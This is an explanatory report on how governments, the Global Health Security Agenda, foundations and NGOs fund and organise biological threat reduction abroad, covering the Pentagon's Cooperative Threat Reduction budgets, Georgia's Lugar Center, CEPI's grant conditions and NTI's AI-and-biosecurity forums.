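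The GHSA's target may draw attention away from biosecurity. The Global Health Security Agenda lists 18 countries that are within two areas of meeting the target, along with the areas where each scores a three and needs only one more point. It recommends concentrating support on these countries to make quick progress. Tajikistan is the only one with biosafety and biosecurity on its list, and it could meet the target by improving its laboratories and border health posts instead. The other 17 either already have a good biosecurity score or need more than one point to reach one.

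### Who runs the GHSA

A steering group of about 15 members sets priorities. Permanent members serve for a whole phase and rotating members for two years. One member country chairs the group each year. WHO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health are permanent advisers under the 2018 framework.

The steering group seeks consensus, as BWC parties do. It also consults the whole membership by email on strategic questions, allowing at least three weeks for replies. Consensus is easier to reach in the steering group than among BWC parties because its 15 or so members are volunteers who already share an aim, and their decisions aren't binding.

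Nongovernmental bodies have a formal place in the GHSA, though only a country can hold the chair. Charities, universities and professional societies can join the GHSA Consortium, which has a permanent seat on the steering group, according to the Global Health Security Agenda's *Join the GHSA*. Companies take part through a Private Sector Roundtable, and younger professionals through their own network.

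Volunteers also do the administration. Members can lend people to an Executive Secretariat, which has committees on results, communications and the coordination of action packages. In the second phase, these subjects were handled by task forces, which are temporary groups that the steering group sets up for particular problems. The Global Health Security Agenda's *Committees* now lists only one task force, on research and development. South Korea proposed its own coordination office to support the work, and ministers welcomed the idea in Seoul.

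The Global Health Security Agenda's *2025 GHSA Expression of Interest Form* (2025) invites members to join or lead any of nine action packages:

- antimicrobial resistance
- biosafety and biosecurity (APP3)
- immunisation
- legal preparedness
- national laboratory systems
- surveillance
- sustainable financing for preparedness
- workforce development
- zoonotic diseases, which pass between animals and people

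Under the second-phase rules, each action package decides its own scope, structure and meeting schedule. A few interested countries can therefore start work without persuading everyone else, but a group can also gradually become inactive when its leaders lose interest.

New members should make at least one concrete commitment, such as undergoing an evaluation, leading a working group or paying for training in another country. The Global Health Security Agenda's *Commitments to Deliver Change* encourages all members to make new commitments every year, and the steering group reviews them before publication. The framework calls for members to hold one another accountable but contains no penalty for breaking a commitment.

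Members also submit their own success stories. In one of the more specific ones, Guinea used public transport to move patient samples to its main laboratories. Delivery times fell from 7–10 days to 24 hours or less, and the share of samples that laboratories rejected fell from more than 10% to less than 1%. The story came from FHI 360, a nonprofit that works on health projects, and doesn't describe what the GHSA contributed.

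### APP3

APP3, short for Action Package Prevent-3, is the part of the GHSA closest to the Global Partnership's biological work. Its members promote biosafety and biosecurity, track countries' scores and match countries that want help to countries that can fund it, according to the GHSA's *APP3 Key Messages & FAQs*. This resembles the Global Partnership's matchmaking, though APP3's public pages don't include a count of its matches.

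APP3's chair has rotated among a wider range of members than the Global Partnership's can, because only G7 countries preside over the Partnership. The Netherlands was the first to chair APP3 in the second phase, followed by Portugal, the Caribbean Public Health Agency, and then Uganda with Africa CDC. The United States and the GHSA Consortium shared the chair in 2023 and 2024. APP3's pages list no later chair.

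The Global Health Security Agenda's *2023 Action Plan* is the most detailed public record of what APP3 intended to do. It lists 34 participating countries, the BWC's support unit, INTERPOL, WHO and many nongovernmental bodies. Staff from the Nuclear Threat Initiative supported the coordination. Members planned to bring soldiers and civilians together on biosafety and biosecurity, reduce risks from new technologies, and involve countries in the global South more. A working group for each aim would hold meetings, report at the end of the year and produce something concrete. That last requirement was easy to meet, since a workshop, a journal article or a one-page summary would count.

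One of those groups, the working group on emerging biological risks, did issue a public statement in 2024, on biosafety and biosecurity in the age of AI. It is the only APP3 post listed on the Global Health Security Agenda's *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) page. APP3 has also published a fact sheet and opened a YouTube channel. Its members may have achieved more through monthly meetings and private introductions, but outsiders have little evidence to judge them by.

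### How it differs from the Global Partnership

| | Global Partnership | GHSA |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 30 countries and the EU | 71 countries and 12 organisations |
| Purpose | Preventing the spread and misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and materials | Preparing for natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks |
| Money | No common fund; members pay for their own projects | No common fund; members cover their own participation and may make voluntary contributions |
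| Ties to WHO | WHO carries out some projects | WHO advises the steering group and leads the evaluations |

How each grouping works depends mostly on its members. The Global Partnership consists mainly of donors, while countries that receive help can also take leading roles in the GHSA. Uganda co-chaired APP3 and Ethiopia has chaired the GHSA. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria were in APP3 in 2023 without being members of the Global Partnership. But the GHSA has less money readily available. Its members can identify a weak laboratory and publicise its score, but someone then has to find a donor.

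The GHSA and the Global Partnership overlap a good deal. The GHSA's second framework describes the Partnership as a body to seek common work with, and it reproduces the Partnership's five biological aims. Some activities appear under both headings, so adding up the two groupings' achievements would count some work twice. For example, Canada, one of the Partnership's most active donors in Africa, supported a Nuclear Threat Initiative meeting of about 50 biosecurity experts in Cape Town, and the GHSA presents the meeting as one of its own success stories.

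### How active it is in 2026

The latest publicly recorded meeting of the Global Health Security Agenda (GHSA) steering group took place on 26 June 2025, with Ethiopia in the chair. The meeting's agenda, in the GHSA's *GHSA Steering Group Meeting* (2025), included an item called "Re-energizing GHSA 2028" and updates on work plans from all nine action packages. There is little public information about the GHSA in 2026 and no record of a chair for that year, so it is unclear who leads it now.

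Ministers appear to have last met in Seoul in November 2022. Representatives of 27 countries, 20 embassies and 10 international organisations attended, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea, a Key Player in Global Health Security*. The second framework scheduled ministerial meetings for 2019, 2021 and 2023. In the third phase, a chair's year ends with a leadership or ministerial meeting only "if needed and appropriate", so the four-year gap since Seoul is allowed.

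The ministers in Seoul also wanted an outside evaluation of the GHSA to be public in 2026. If it is finished, it is hard to find, as is anything else the GHSA may have published this year. Delegates from 88 countries and territories attended the Global Health Security Conference in Kuala Lumpur in June, according to *Final Conference Report GHS2026* (2026), but the conference is run by the Global Health Security Network, a separate charity with a similar name, so it is not evidence that the GHSA is active. The GHSA's working groups may still be meeting without any public record. A government that wanted to raise a new biological threat with them could write to a general email address, but it would struggle to find out who the chair is.

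## How do governments run biological threat reduction abroad?

Much of the money for the Global Partnership's biological projects, such as improving security at weak laboratories, comes from a few national threat reduction programmes. The United States has the oldest and largest. Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom run smaller ones, and the European Union pays for projects through its own network and through international bodies. The Pentagon hires contractors to put up buildings, while Canada mostly gives grants to organisations that already know the recipient country.

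### From nuclear warheads to pathogen collections

In late 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, and its long-range nuclear weapons were spread across Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. US senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its existing budget on helping those countries secure and destroy the weapons. They argued that dismantling a missile with its owner's consent was cheaper and safer than defending against it. The law passed that December, and the Nunn-Lugar programme later officially became Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR). Nunn later co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

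The biological work began later. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had kept a biological weapons programme long after it joined the BWC. The programme left behind production plants, collections of dangerous strains and thousands of scientists whose salaries had shrunk or stopped. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, CTR paid to dismantle a Soviet plant built to make anthrax by the tonne. In 2002 an American team worked with Uzbekistan to destroy anthrax that the Soviet military had buried on an island in the Aral Sea. Russia never opened its military biological institutes to CTR, and it let its main CTR agreement expire in 2013.

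Dismantling a plant finishes the job, but a country may have good reasons to keep a strain collection. The Soviet Union had run a network of anti-plague stations that tracked plague and similar diseases in wild animals. Georgia's station dates from 1937, and *NCDC / Lugar Center Capacities and Current Activities* (Imnadze, 2018) traces the national collection of bacteria and viruses that grew out of it to 1971. Georgian doctors still needed the collection to identify outbreaks, so the Americans turned from demolition to paying for the construction of safer places to keep and study pathogens.

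In 2003 Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend some of the money outside the former Soviet Union, and the biological work later spread to Africa, Asia and the Middle East. By then that work was hard to distinguish from public health. The programme funded the laboratory in Thailand that first detected the coronavirus outside China, in January 2020, according to Roll Call's *Congress trims funding for Pentagon chem bio programs* (2023).

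### How the American programme works

The Biological Threat Reduction Program is the biological part of CTR. Its authority comes from the Cooperative Threat Reduction Act, which Congress passed in 2014 to replace a patchwork of earlier laws. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) may work with civilian as well as military departments abroad, according to its *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book*. Civilian partners matter for biology because health and agriculture ministries usually hold the dangerous pathogens.

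Work in a new country normally requires two agreements before contractors can start. The first, often called an umbrella agreement, is between the US and host governments. It covers tax, liability, the legal status of American staff and checks on how the host uses the aid, much as the Global Partnership's guidelines do. The second is between the Pentagon and a particular ministry in the host country, and covers the biological work.

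The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which the Pentagon set up in 1998, manages the projects. They typically include laboratories for diagnosing dangerous diseases, secure storage for pathogen strains, software for tracking samples and reporting cases, training, and joint research with local scientists. The host government eventually owns the buildings and equipment. The agency also supports American nuclear forces and provides expertise on deeply buried military targets, according to its *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025). A health ministry that accepts a laboratory from the agency is therefore dealing with a branch of the American military, a connection that features in Russian allegations about the laboratories.

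The State Department runs its own smaller programme, the Biosecurity Engagement Program. Its aims are to stop adversaries from developing or using biological weapons against Americans and to protect American biotechnology, according to *Countering Biological Weapons Threats* (2026), a notice for grant applicants from the Bureau of International Security-Nonproliferation. These aims are narrower than the one Roll Call attributes to the Pentagon's programme, which is to help countries deal with outbreaks whatever their cause.

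### What the Pentagon spends

Biological threat reduction is the largest part of the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) budget. For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 3838* allocated it $160.4 million of the programme's $282.8 million, matching the administration's request. Global nuclear security, which is close to the original purpose of the Nunn-Lugar law, received $30.6 million. The bill would let the Pentagon commit the money over three years, which suits construction projects better than a one-year budget.

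In the early 2020s, presidents of both parties repeatedly asked for less than Congress wanted to spend.

| Fiscal year | President's request for the biological programme (US$ million) | What Congress provided (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 127 | 225 |
| 2022 | 124 | more than 225 |
| 2023 | 225 | 235 |
| 2026 | 160 | total for CTR as requested |

The first of these requests would have cut the programme from $203 million. According to Roll Call's *Hill recoils at proposed cut to Pentagon anti pandemic effort* (2020), the Pentagon wanted the money for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It told Congress in early February 2020, when coronavirus cases were already appearing, that the biological programme and related efforts addressed "low-to-near zero probability threats". A year later the Biden administration proposed a 45% cut. In its budget documents, it attributed the decrease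 to the extra money Congress had added the year before, according to Arms Control Today's *Biden Budget Cuts Threat Reduction Efforts*.

In 2026 Congress kept CTR's total at the requested level. For 2027 the administration has asked for $221.3 million, about a fifth less, and wants allies to carry more of the burden. The Department of War gives a single figure for all of CTR, but if biology kept its 2026 share, it would get roughly $125 million.

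These swings matter more in partner countries than in Washington. A laboratory takes years to build and then runs for decades, but a ministry deciding whether to accept one can't know what the Pentagon will be able to offer three budgets later.

### Canada's grants

Canada's Weapons Threat Reduction Program is the country's main contribution to the Global Partnership. Its core funding is C$73.4 million a year, which the government has not adjusted for inflation, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Evaluation of the Weapons Threat Reduction Program (WTRP), 2018-19 to 2023-24* (2025). The money comes from Canada's international assistance budget rather than its defence budget. About C$63.5 million goes to grants and contributions to bodies such as INTERPOL and the World Organisation for Animal Health. About C$6 million covers management and operations, and another C$3 million pays for other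 Canadian departments to take part.

Over six years the programme's five portfolios spent the following amounts:

| Portfolio | Spending (C$ million) | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Biological security | 237 | 114 |
| Nuclear and radiological security | 186 | 101 |
| Chemical security | 57 | 29 |
| Conventional weapons | 25 | 23 |
| Help with Resolution 1540 | 13 | 16 |

The average biological project cost about C$2.1 million. That pays for several years of training or a good deal of equipment, but a new high-containment laboratory costs far more. Many of the projects cover several countries. Across all portfolios, Ukraine was the largest single beneficiary, with 12% of spending.

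The biological total also includes a large one-off increase in 2020–21, when the government channelled extra money for COVID-19 through the biological portfolio. The programme spent C$167 million that year, up from C$66 million the year before and about C$94 million above its core budget. If most of the C$94 million went on the pandemic, up to two fifths of the six-year biological total was emergency aid. A Global Partnership list of biosecurity news from the period includes a Canadian delivery of 120,000 N95 masks to Vietnam, which helped health workers but did little to secure pathogen collections.

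Canada's programme can spend money quickly this way because it doesn't have to negotiate and supervise construction. It received extra funds in every year but one and spent virtually all the money it was given. But it depends on finding good implementing partners, and new projects tend to come from organisations it already knows.

### Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Germany relies on its own scientists. Since 2013, the Federal Foreign Office has funded the German Biosecurity Programme, which pairs laboratories in partner countries with German institutions such as the Robert Koch Institute and the military's Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology. Staff from both sides train together and often stay in touch for years. The programme has operated in Kazakhstan and other countries, and in 2020 it helped Sudan with COVID-19 testing. Construction is a smaller part of the programme,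 so partners are less likely to be left with facilities they cannot run, although they may still depend on German reagents and visits.

The United Kingdom pays for laboratory safety and training abroad through its International Biological Security Programme, but it spends far more at home. The government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July, lists more than £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres in Britain. It also lists £15 million from the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for security work across departments, to fill gaps in biological security. Some of the fund's projects are also domestic, including a publicity campaign about illegal imports at the border.

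The European Union's CBRN Centres of Excellence, which began in 2010, are a network of some sixty partner countries in eight regions, not a set of laboratories. Each region has a small secretariat. A partner country sets up a team from its ministries, police and laboratories, assesses its own needs and proposes projects with its neighbours. The EU then selects projects and pays an outside organisation to carry them out. Partner governments get more say over what they receive than they would from a donor with a fixed list of equipment, but projects that several countries have to agree on can be slow to start.

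The EU has also supported the BWC directly with more than €14 million since 2006, mostly for capacity building in developing countries, according to UNODA's *European Union support to the Biological Weapons Convention*. The Pentagon's biological programme receives about ten times that total in a single year.

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) is the oldest of the joint bodies. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create it in 1992, and it opened in Moscow in 1994. At first it paid Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills to another government. Russia left in 2015 and the centre moved to Kazakhstan. Its projects now include work with little connection to weapons. In 2018, for example, Georgian scientists had ISTC projects on bovine tuberculosis in the South Caucasus and on bacteria that resist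 last-resort antibiotics.

### A laboratory in Georgia

The Richard Lugar Center for Public Health Research in Tbilisi, named after the senator, shows how long this kind of work takes. The American and Georgian governments signed a framework agreement in 1997. Their defence ministries agreed in 2002 to keep pathogens and expertise out of biological weapons programmes, and construction started in 2004, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Georgia.

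The Pentagon paid for a wider system around the building. Its contractor, Bechtel National, built a disease monitoring station at an agriculture ministry laboratory and set up a temporary reference laboratory, the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports. Bechtel also installed an electronic inventory at the National Center for Disease Control and Public Health, which held the country's most dangerous strains.

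The new laboratory took about seven years to build and opened in March 2011. That July, the Georgian government made it a separate legal body. By 2013 the government had concluded that the laboratory was not working effectively, and it decided to hand it to the disease control centre. A decree of 7 May gave officials three months to wind up the separate body and transfer its property, according to DFWatch, a Georgian news site that called the project the largest American investment in the country in ten years. The laboratory became fully operational in August 2013, according to Chanturia's *Lugar Center in Service of Public Health in Georgia*.

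Georgia owns the Lugar Center and its equipment, as the US Embassy has also said in a statement carried by Rustavi 2's *We look forward to continuing that work and cooperation* (2024). *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (Lentzos, 2018) reports that a US Army research institute was still a tenant there, with nine military staff, when officials and experts from 17 countries visited.

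By then the centre was doing a lot of ordinary public health work. In 2017 its staff tested for influenza, measles, polio and whooping cough, and it served as a polio reference laboratory for neighbouring Armenia. They also examined more than 1,000 soil samples and 1,300 rodents for dangerous pathogens. Its researchers had discovered Akhmeta virus, a new relative of smallpox. The most dangerous strains in its collection, including 580 strains of anthrax bacteria in 1,461 vials, were audited every year. These results support the case for building the centre, since Georgia has naturally occurring anthrax and plague and needs somewhere to diagnose them.

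The centre's accounts for 2017 show what this cost.

| Item | Georgian lari (million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Research and other projects | 5.64 | 59% |
| Salaries | 1.61 | 17% |
| Operating costs | 1.41 | 15% |
| Security | 0.42 | 4% |
| Laboratory supplies | 0.39 | 4% |

Excluding the projects, the centre cost about 3.8 million lari a year, or roughly one lari for every person in Georgia. The projects cost more than that, and most of the funders Imnadze lists were foreign, including the Pentagon, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the EU and Germany.

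Georgia's government says it has fully financed the centre and the wider laboratory network since 2018. This must mean basic running costs, because American agencies were still paying for projects in 2024. That August, Mchedlidze (2024) reported in The Messenger, a Tbilisi newspaper, that the United States had suspended funding and that Georgia's president blamed her own government. The health minister put the loss at no more than 2 million lari across the centre and its parent institution, according to Sakartvelos Ambebi's *US suspends funding for Lugar Laboratory and NCDC projects, minister confirms*. The centre could survive this loss because Georgia was already paying its fixed costs, but the suspension threatened its research.

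### Why high-containment laboratories are hard to keep running

Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 3 is meant for pathogens that can cause serious or lethal disease, often through the air, and the building itself helps contain them. Fans keep the air pressure inside lower than outside, so air leaks in rather than out, and fine filters clean the exhaust. Floors, walls and doors must be sealed well enough for staff to disinfect a whole room with gas, and machines sterilise the waste before it leaves.

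Most of this costs money even when nobody is working. The fans usually run day and night, and a power cut can stop them, so the laboratory needs generators and fuel. Specialists have to test the filters and safety cabinets, usually once a year, and may have to fly in from abroad. A broken control panel may need a part that only one foreign company makes. If a ministry postpones these jobs to save money, the laboratory's staff may lose their protection without any visible change.

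Georgia had trouble with this even with American help. The designers had planned more level 3 space than the country could use. Rooms for infected animals failed certification because of faults in the cage-washing equipment, floor joints, wall coverings and seals. The centre used them for blood tests and preparing field samples instead, and ran other rooms designed for level 3 at level 2, which is much cheaper. Managers told the visitors in 2018 that they saw no need for the extra space in the foreseeable future. Only 392 of the laboratories' 2,119 square metres were working at level 3. Staff there ran 550 to 750 diagnostic tests on dangerous pathogens a year, or two or three each working day.

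The staffing was just as demanding. The centre had 61 scientists and needed almost as many people to maintain and guard the building. It employed only one engineer itself, hired a company with 21 staff for maintenance, and relied on the state police for 33 guards. A middle-income country with a trained workforce can manage that, but a poorer one may struggle to keep engineers who could earn more at a mining company or abroad.

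Donors' rules make the problem worse. A construction budget is finite and produces a building that a minister can open, whereas few parliaments like to vote to pay a foreign country's electricity bill indefinitely. So donors often build more than the host can maintain, then fund research projects that help cover the overheads. When those projects end, the pathogens are still there, and someone has to pay to keep the building ventilated.

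There are good reasons to build some of these laboratories anyway. Moving strains from several poorly guarded collections into one secure place leaves fewer places to steal them from, and doctors in a country where anthrax occurs naturally need somewhere safe to grow it. But consolidation also puts the most dangerous material in one building, so a failure there would have worse consequences.

Countries can avoid part of the cost. Many modern tests detect a pathogen's genetic material after staff have killed the organism, so a laboratory can do much of its diagnosis at level 2 and keep a small level 3 room for live cultures. Countries can also share a laboratory, as Armenia does with Georgia for polio, though a government may not want to send samples across a border during an outbreak, when it needs the results most. In February 2023, Global Partnership members launched a Grand Challenge for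 Sustainable Laboratories to find designs that poorer countries can afford to run. They have worked on it with the World Organisation for Animal Health.

The imagined country with anthrax in an ordinary freezer probably doesn't need a level 3 laboratory to make that freezer safe. A locked room, a generator and an inventory would remove most of the danger, and the veterinary service could pay for their upkeep itself.

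## What do foundations and nongovernmental groups add?

Foundations and nongovernmental groups do a good deal of the training of laboratory staff and the research on dangers that no ministry has budgeted for yet. A veterinary laboratory that can lock up its anthrax cheaply, for example, still needs trained staff. Some groups fund projects, and others carry them out for governments. A few attach safety conditions to research grants or bring together experts from countries whose governments distrust each other.

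### Private funders and their grants

Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is probably the most important private funder in the field. It works with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Biosecurity is a fairly small part of their giving. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announces a far larger sum for global health than they give to biosecurity.

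Coefficient has made more than 140 biosecurity grants worth over $260 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, which works out at a little under $2 million each. It is now speeding up. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for applications that closed in May 2026, the biosecurity team expected to direct more than $100 million this year. It wanted projects of four kinds:

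- protective equipment and clean air, such as stockpiles of respirators for key workers
- technical safeguards, such as tests of whether AI models can help experts with dangerous pathogens
- policy and advocacy, including campaigns for laws on DNA orders
- recruitment and training, such as fellowships for people entering the field

Applicants first sent no more than 500 words. Coefficient aimed to reply by the end of June and to spend another month or two investigating the proposals it liked.

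Sentinel Bio, a smaller fund, focuses on AI models for biology and on companies that sell DNA, and it also advises other donors. In 2026 it supported policy work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the RAND research institute and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter in which groups in the field report their own news.

The table lists some individual grants. The Coefficient figures come from Open Philanthropy's grants list, and the Johns Hopkins figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*. The rest come from the MacArthur Foundation, SecureBio and UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026).

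| Funder | Recipient | US$ million | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation | Sentinel, a disease surveillance project unconnected with Sentinel Bio | 100 | Detecting and responding to outbreaks |
| OpenAI Foundation | SecureBio | 17.2 | Faster detection of new pathogens |
| Coefficient Giving | Council on Strategic Risks | 6.53 | Fellowships, policy work and running costs |
| Coefficient Giving | SecureBio | 4 | General support |
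| Hewlett Foundation | University of Virginia researchers | 3.4 | Comparing AI test scores with real laboratory ability |
| A donor advised by Sentinel Bio | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 1.08 | General support |
| Coefficient Giving | Blueprint Biosecurity | 0.9 | General support in 2024 |

AI companies and their charities are newer to the field. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience when Zaremba described the programme in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The programme covers protection against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, model safety and young people, but Zaremba does not give a figure for each.

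The foundation's grant to SecureBio pays for a year of work on metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, and so can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. SecureBio currently takes fourteen days to get from a sample to a usable result and wants to cut that to three. Most of the gain should come from faster transport, automated laboratory work and quicker data processing. SecureBio also plans to collect nasal swabs in three more cities.

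### How private money compares with government budgets

If Coefficient spends $100 million in 2026, that will be more than 60% of the roughly $160 million the Pentagon planned for its biological programme in fiscal year 2026, and more than the core budget of Canada's whole threat reduction programme. That is a lot for one private grantmaker, but governments have been spending at this level for much longer. Congress gave the Pentagon's programme $235 million for 2023 alone, nearly as much as Coefficient reports for all its biosecurity grants since it began this work in about 2015.

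Governments and foundations mostly fund different things. The Pentagon pays for laboratories, pathogen storage and training in other countries. Coefficient's call for proposals lists dozens of sample projects, from household air filters to a journalism series, but none involves securing a pathogen collection in a poorer country. A government with anthrax in an ordinary freezer would still do better to approach Canada or the Pentagon than Coefficient.

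Contributions from AI companies are harder to compare because part of their value isn't cash. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain is putting £100 million of public money into a new AI biosecurity laboratory, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. The companies set the price of their own credits, so £200 million may be far more than the contribution costs them. The laboratory also can't use credits or model access to pay technicians or buy reagents.

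### Carrying out projects for governments

A foreign ministry that wants to train laboratory staff abroad rarely has biosafety teachers, so it pays an organisation that does. For the biosafety degree in Kenya, Canada relies on both the university and the International Federation of Biosafety Associations. The federation's members are associations of biosafety professionals, so it can draw on people who work in the field and will still be there when the grant ends.

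Governments also use nongovernmental groups to get people to meetings. Canada, Finland, two international bodies and a health security fund paid all travel costs for 79 delegates from low- and middle-income countries to attend the Global Health Security Conference in Kuala Lumpur in June 2026, according to the Global Health Security Network's *Final Conference Report* (2026). People from low- and middle-income countries gave 21% of the talks and 55% of the posters. Bursaries help people attend, but the gap between these shares suggests that speakers from richer countries still dominate the main sessions.

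Some groups organise meetings with defence ministries. In June 2026, the Council on Strategic Risks, a policy institute in Washington, and Poland's Ministry of National Defense held one in Warsaw, where officials and experts discussed biodefence and the effects of AI. A small institute can invite companies and academics to such an event without the formality of a government conference.

### CEPI's conditions on research money

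The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccine research with money from governments and foundations. Its 100 Days Mission aims to have vaccines against a new pandemic threat ready within 100 days. Working that fast with dangerous viruses creates risks, and safety laws differ between countries, so CEPI has written its own biosecurity policy for the researchers it funds. *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*, by Shallcross and Hebbeler, describes nine areas the policy covers.

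Several of the nine requirements are ordinary good practice, such as obeying the law, assessing risks, storing samples properly and planning for emergencies. Others deal with newer problems, requiring researchers to consider whether their work could produce a virus with greater epidemic potential, protect sensitive data, and responsibly buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it. The ninth covers emerging technologies, which for CEPI includes AI design tools.

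Conditions like these can fill some of the gap that the BWC leaves in national law. For example, if a vaccine laboratory in a country that has joined the BWC but passed no biosecurity statute wants CEPI's money, it has to accept duties that its parliament has never imposed. CEPI can write those duties into a contract without waiting for the parliament to act or the treaty's parties to agree. The duties don't apply to laboratories that CEPI doesn't fund, such as a veterinary laboratory in the same city.

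CEPI planned to start with new grantees and to add the policy to its Third Party Code, the rules for organisations it works with, in mid-2026. The policy's effect will depend on whether CEPI is willing to withhold money from a good vaccine project with poor security. Withholding money would be hard to defend in an epidemic, when everyone wants the vaccine quickly.

CEPI is also building an AI system to speed up vaccine design, and in September 2025 it began working with Sentinel Bio on safeguards for the system (Tessa and Anemone, 2025, *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025*). One option is managed access, which would let only people who pass a check use the riskiest models.

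Other funders could copy CEPI's biosecurity policy, which supports the International Bio Funders Compact, an initiative to make biosecurity part of how funders choose and manage grants. Grant conditions work better if many funders adopt similar ones, because a researcher who dislikes one funder's conditions can look for another funder.

### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI runs the AIxBio Global Forum, which brings together people who work on AI, biology and security. It has more than 25 members. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists members from Google DeepMind, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, CEPI, Sentinel Bio, Tianjin University in China and research bodies in India, Jordan and Nigeria. Two working groups, one on biological design tools and one on assessing risks, do the technical work. Teran reports that their autumn sessions drew more than 50 experts, some from major AI companies.

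In July 2025 the Forum issued a public statement, which 43 people have now signed. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church, the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and an Anthropic employee. Signatories from Chinese institutions include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All signed as individuals, so the statement does not commit their employers.

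NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI* warns that AI could help more people cause biological harm, make the worst attacks worse and weaken defences such as synthesis screening. Its signatories thought that AI-assisted design of pathogens more dangerous than natural ones might be feasible within a few years if developers didn't build enough safeguards. They asked, in very general terms, for governments, companies, universities, charities and civil society to work together on rules and technical protections.

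NTI added more specific recommendations of its own in *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. It asks governments and private funders to pay for research on safeguards, and funders of biology to consider safety when they choose projects. It also wants governments to spread good practices, as they emerge, through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. NTI took the statement to Geneva as well, where it held an event alongside the BWC working group's 2025 meeting, according to its *A Call to Action* (2025). Diplomats could hear the experts there without having to agree on a text.

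In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, started a third group under the Forum, with technical advice from SecureBio. Its members test the biological abilities of AI systems in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two testers can get different results from the same model because they set it up differently. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) gives the example of a model that runs at "high" reasoning effort in one test and "max" in another. If the testers don't report the setting, readers may think the models differ.

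The group plans a common reporting template and shared definitions. It will also give its members the same test result and ask what each would decide about releasing the model. If they disagree, the exercise should show whether they read the evidence differently or tolerate different amounts of risk.

NTI invites the participants to these meetings and doesn't publish their names. Participants may discuss only public information, and they may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards or laboratory instructions. These limits probably make it easier for Chinese and American experts to take part without breaking their countries' laws or their employers' rules. But the group therefore can't examine secret results or unreleased models, and it has no power to certify a model as safe.

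Poorer countries have less influence over this work. In an older survey of 141 countries in the global South, only 27% had a national AI strategy and none of those strategies covered biosecurity, according to NTI's *Exploring AI-Biosecurity Governance in the Global South*. NTI advises these countries to press for rules where companies develop the models. A seat at the Forum for a Nigerian or Indian expert is a start, but the expert doesn't represent a government.

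### Unofficial talks with Chinese experts

Diplomats use the term Track II for talks between people who are not negotiating for their governments. Participants can try out ideas that an official would need permission to mention, and they can report back informally. Neither China nor Russia belongs to the Global Partnership, so its meetings can't provide this kind of contact with them.

NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) held a Track II dialogue on biosecurity in Beijing in November 2025, after an earlier round online. NTI reports that the participants were American and Chinese experts from universities, companies and nongovernmental groups. In February 2026, the two organizations published the resulting *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, signed by the dialogue's chairs, Jaime Yassif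 of NTI and Dai Huaicheng of CACDA.

They make seven requests of the international community. The most concrete is for mandatory synthesis screening, in line with each country's laws. They also want international frameworks to prevent mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural living things. Nobody can make such an organism yet, but some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise it. NTI and CACDA agree that such organisms "should never be created". The other requests are for:

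- more cooperation against misuse by non-state actors
- joint assessments of new risks, including those from AI
- investment in technical safeguards
- common standards for overseeing research that people could misuse
- training for younger specialists

Agreement was probably easier because the statement is about terrorists and other non-state actors. It does not cover states' own weapons programmes or verification of the BWC, which are much harder subjects for China and the United States. Even so, a Chinese and an American organisation have publicly backed compulsory screening, and officials in either country can cite that if they want to propose it.

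A wider dialogue also includes Russians. INHR, a nongovernmental organisation with an office in Geneva, runs it with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its participants come from 13 countries, and the organisers call it trilateral because it brings together Americans, Chinese and an international group. Most of its work concerns military AI, and many participants are retired generals and diplomats. In May 2024 the dialogue set up a group on AI and biology, which met in Thailand, in the United States and online. In 2025 the group also met experts in Geneva and Shanghai.

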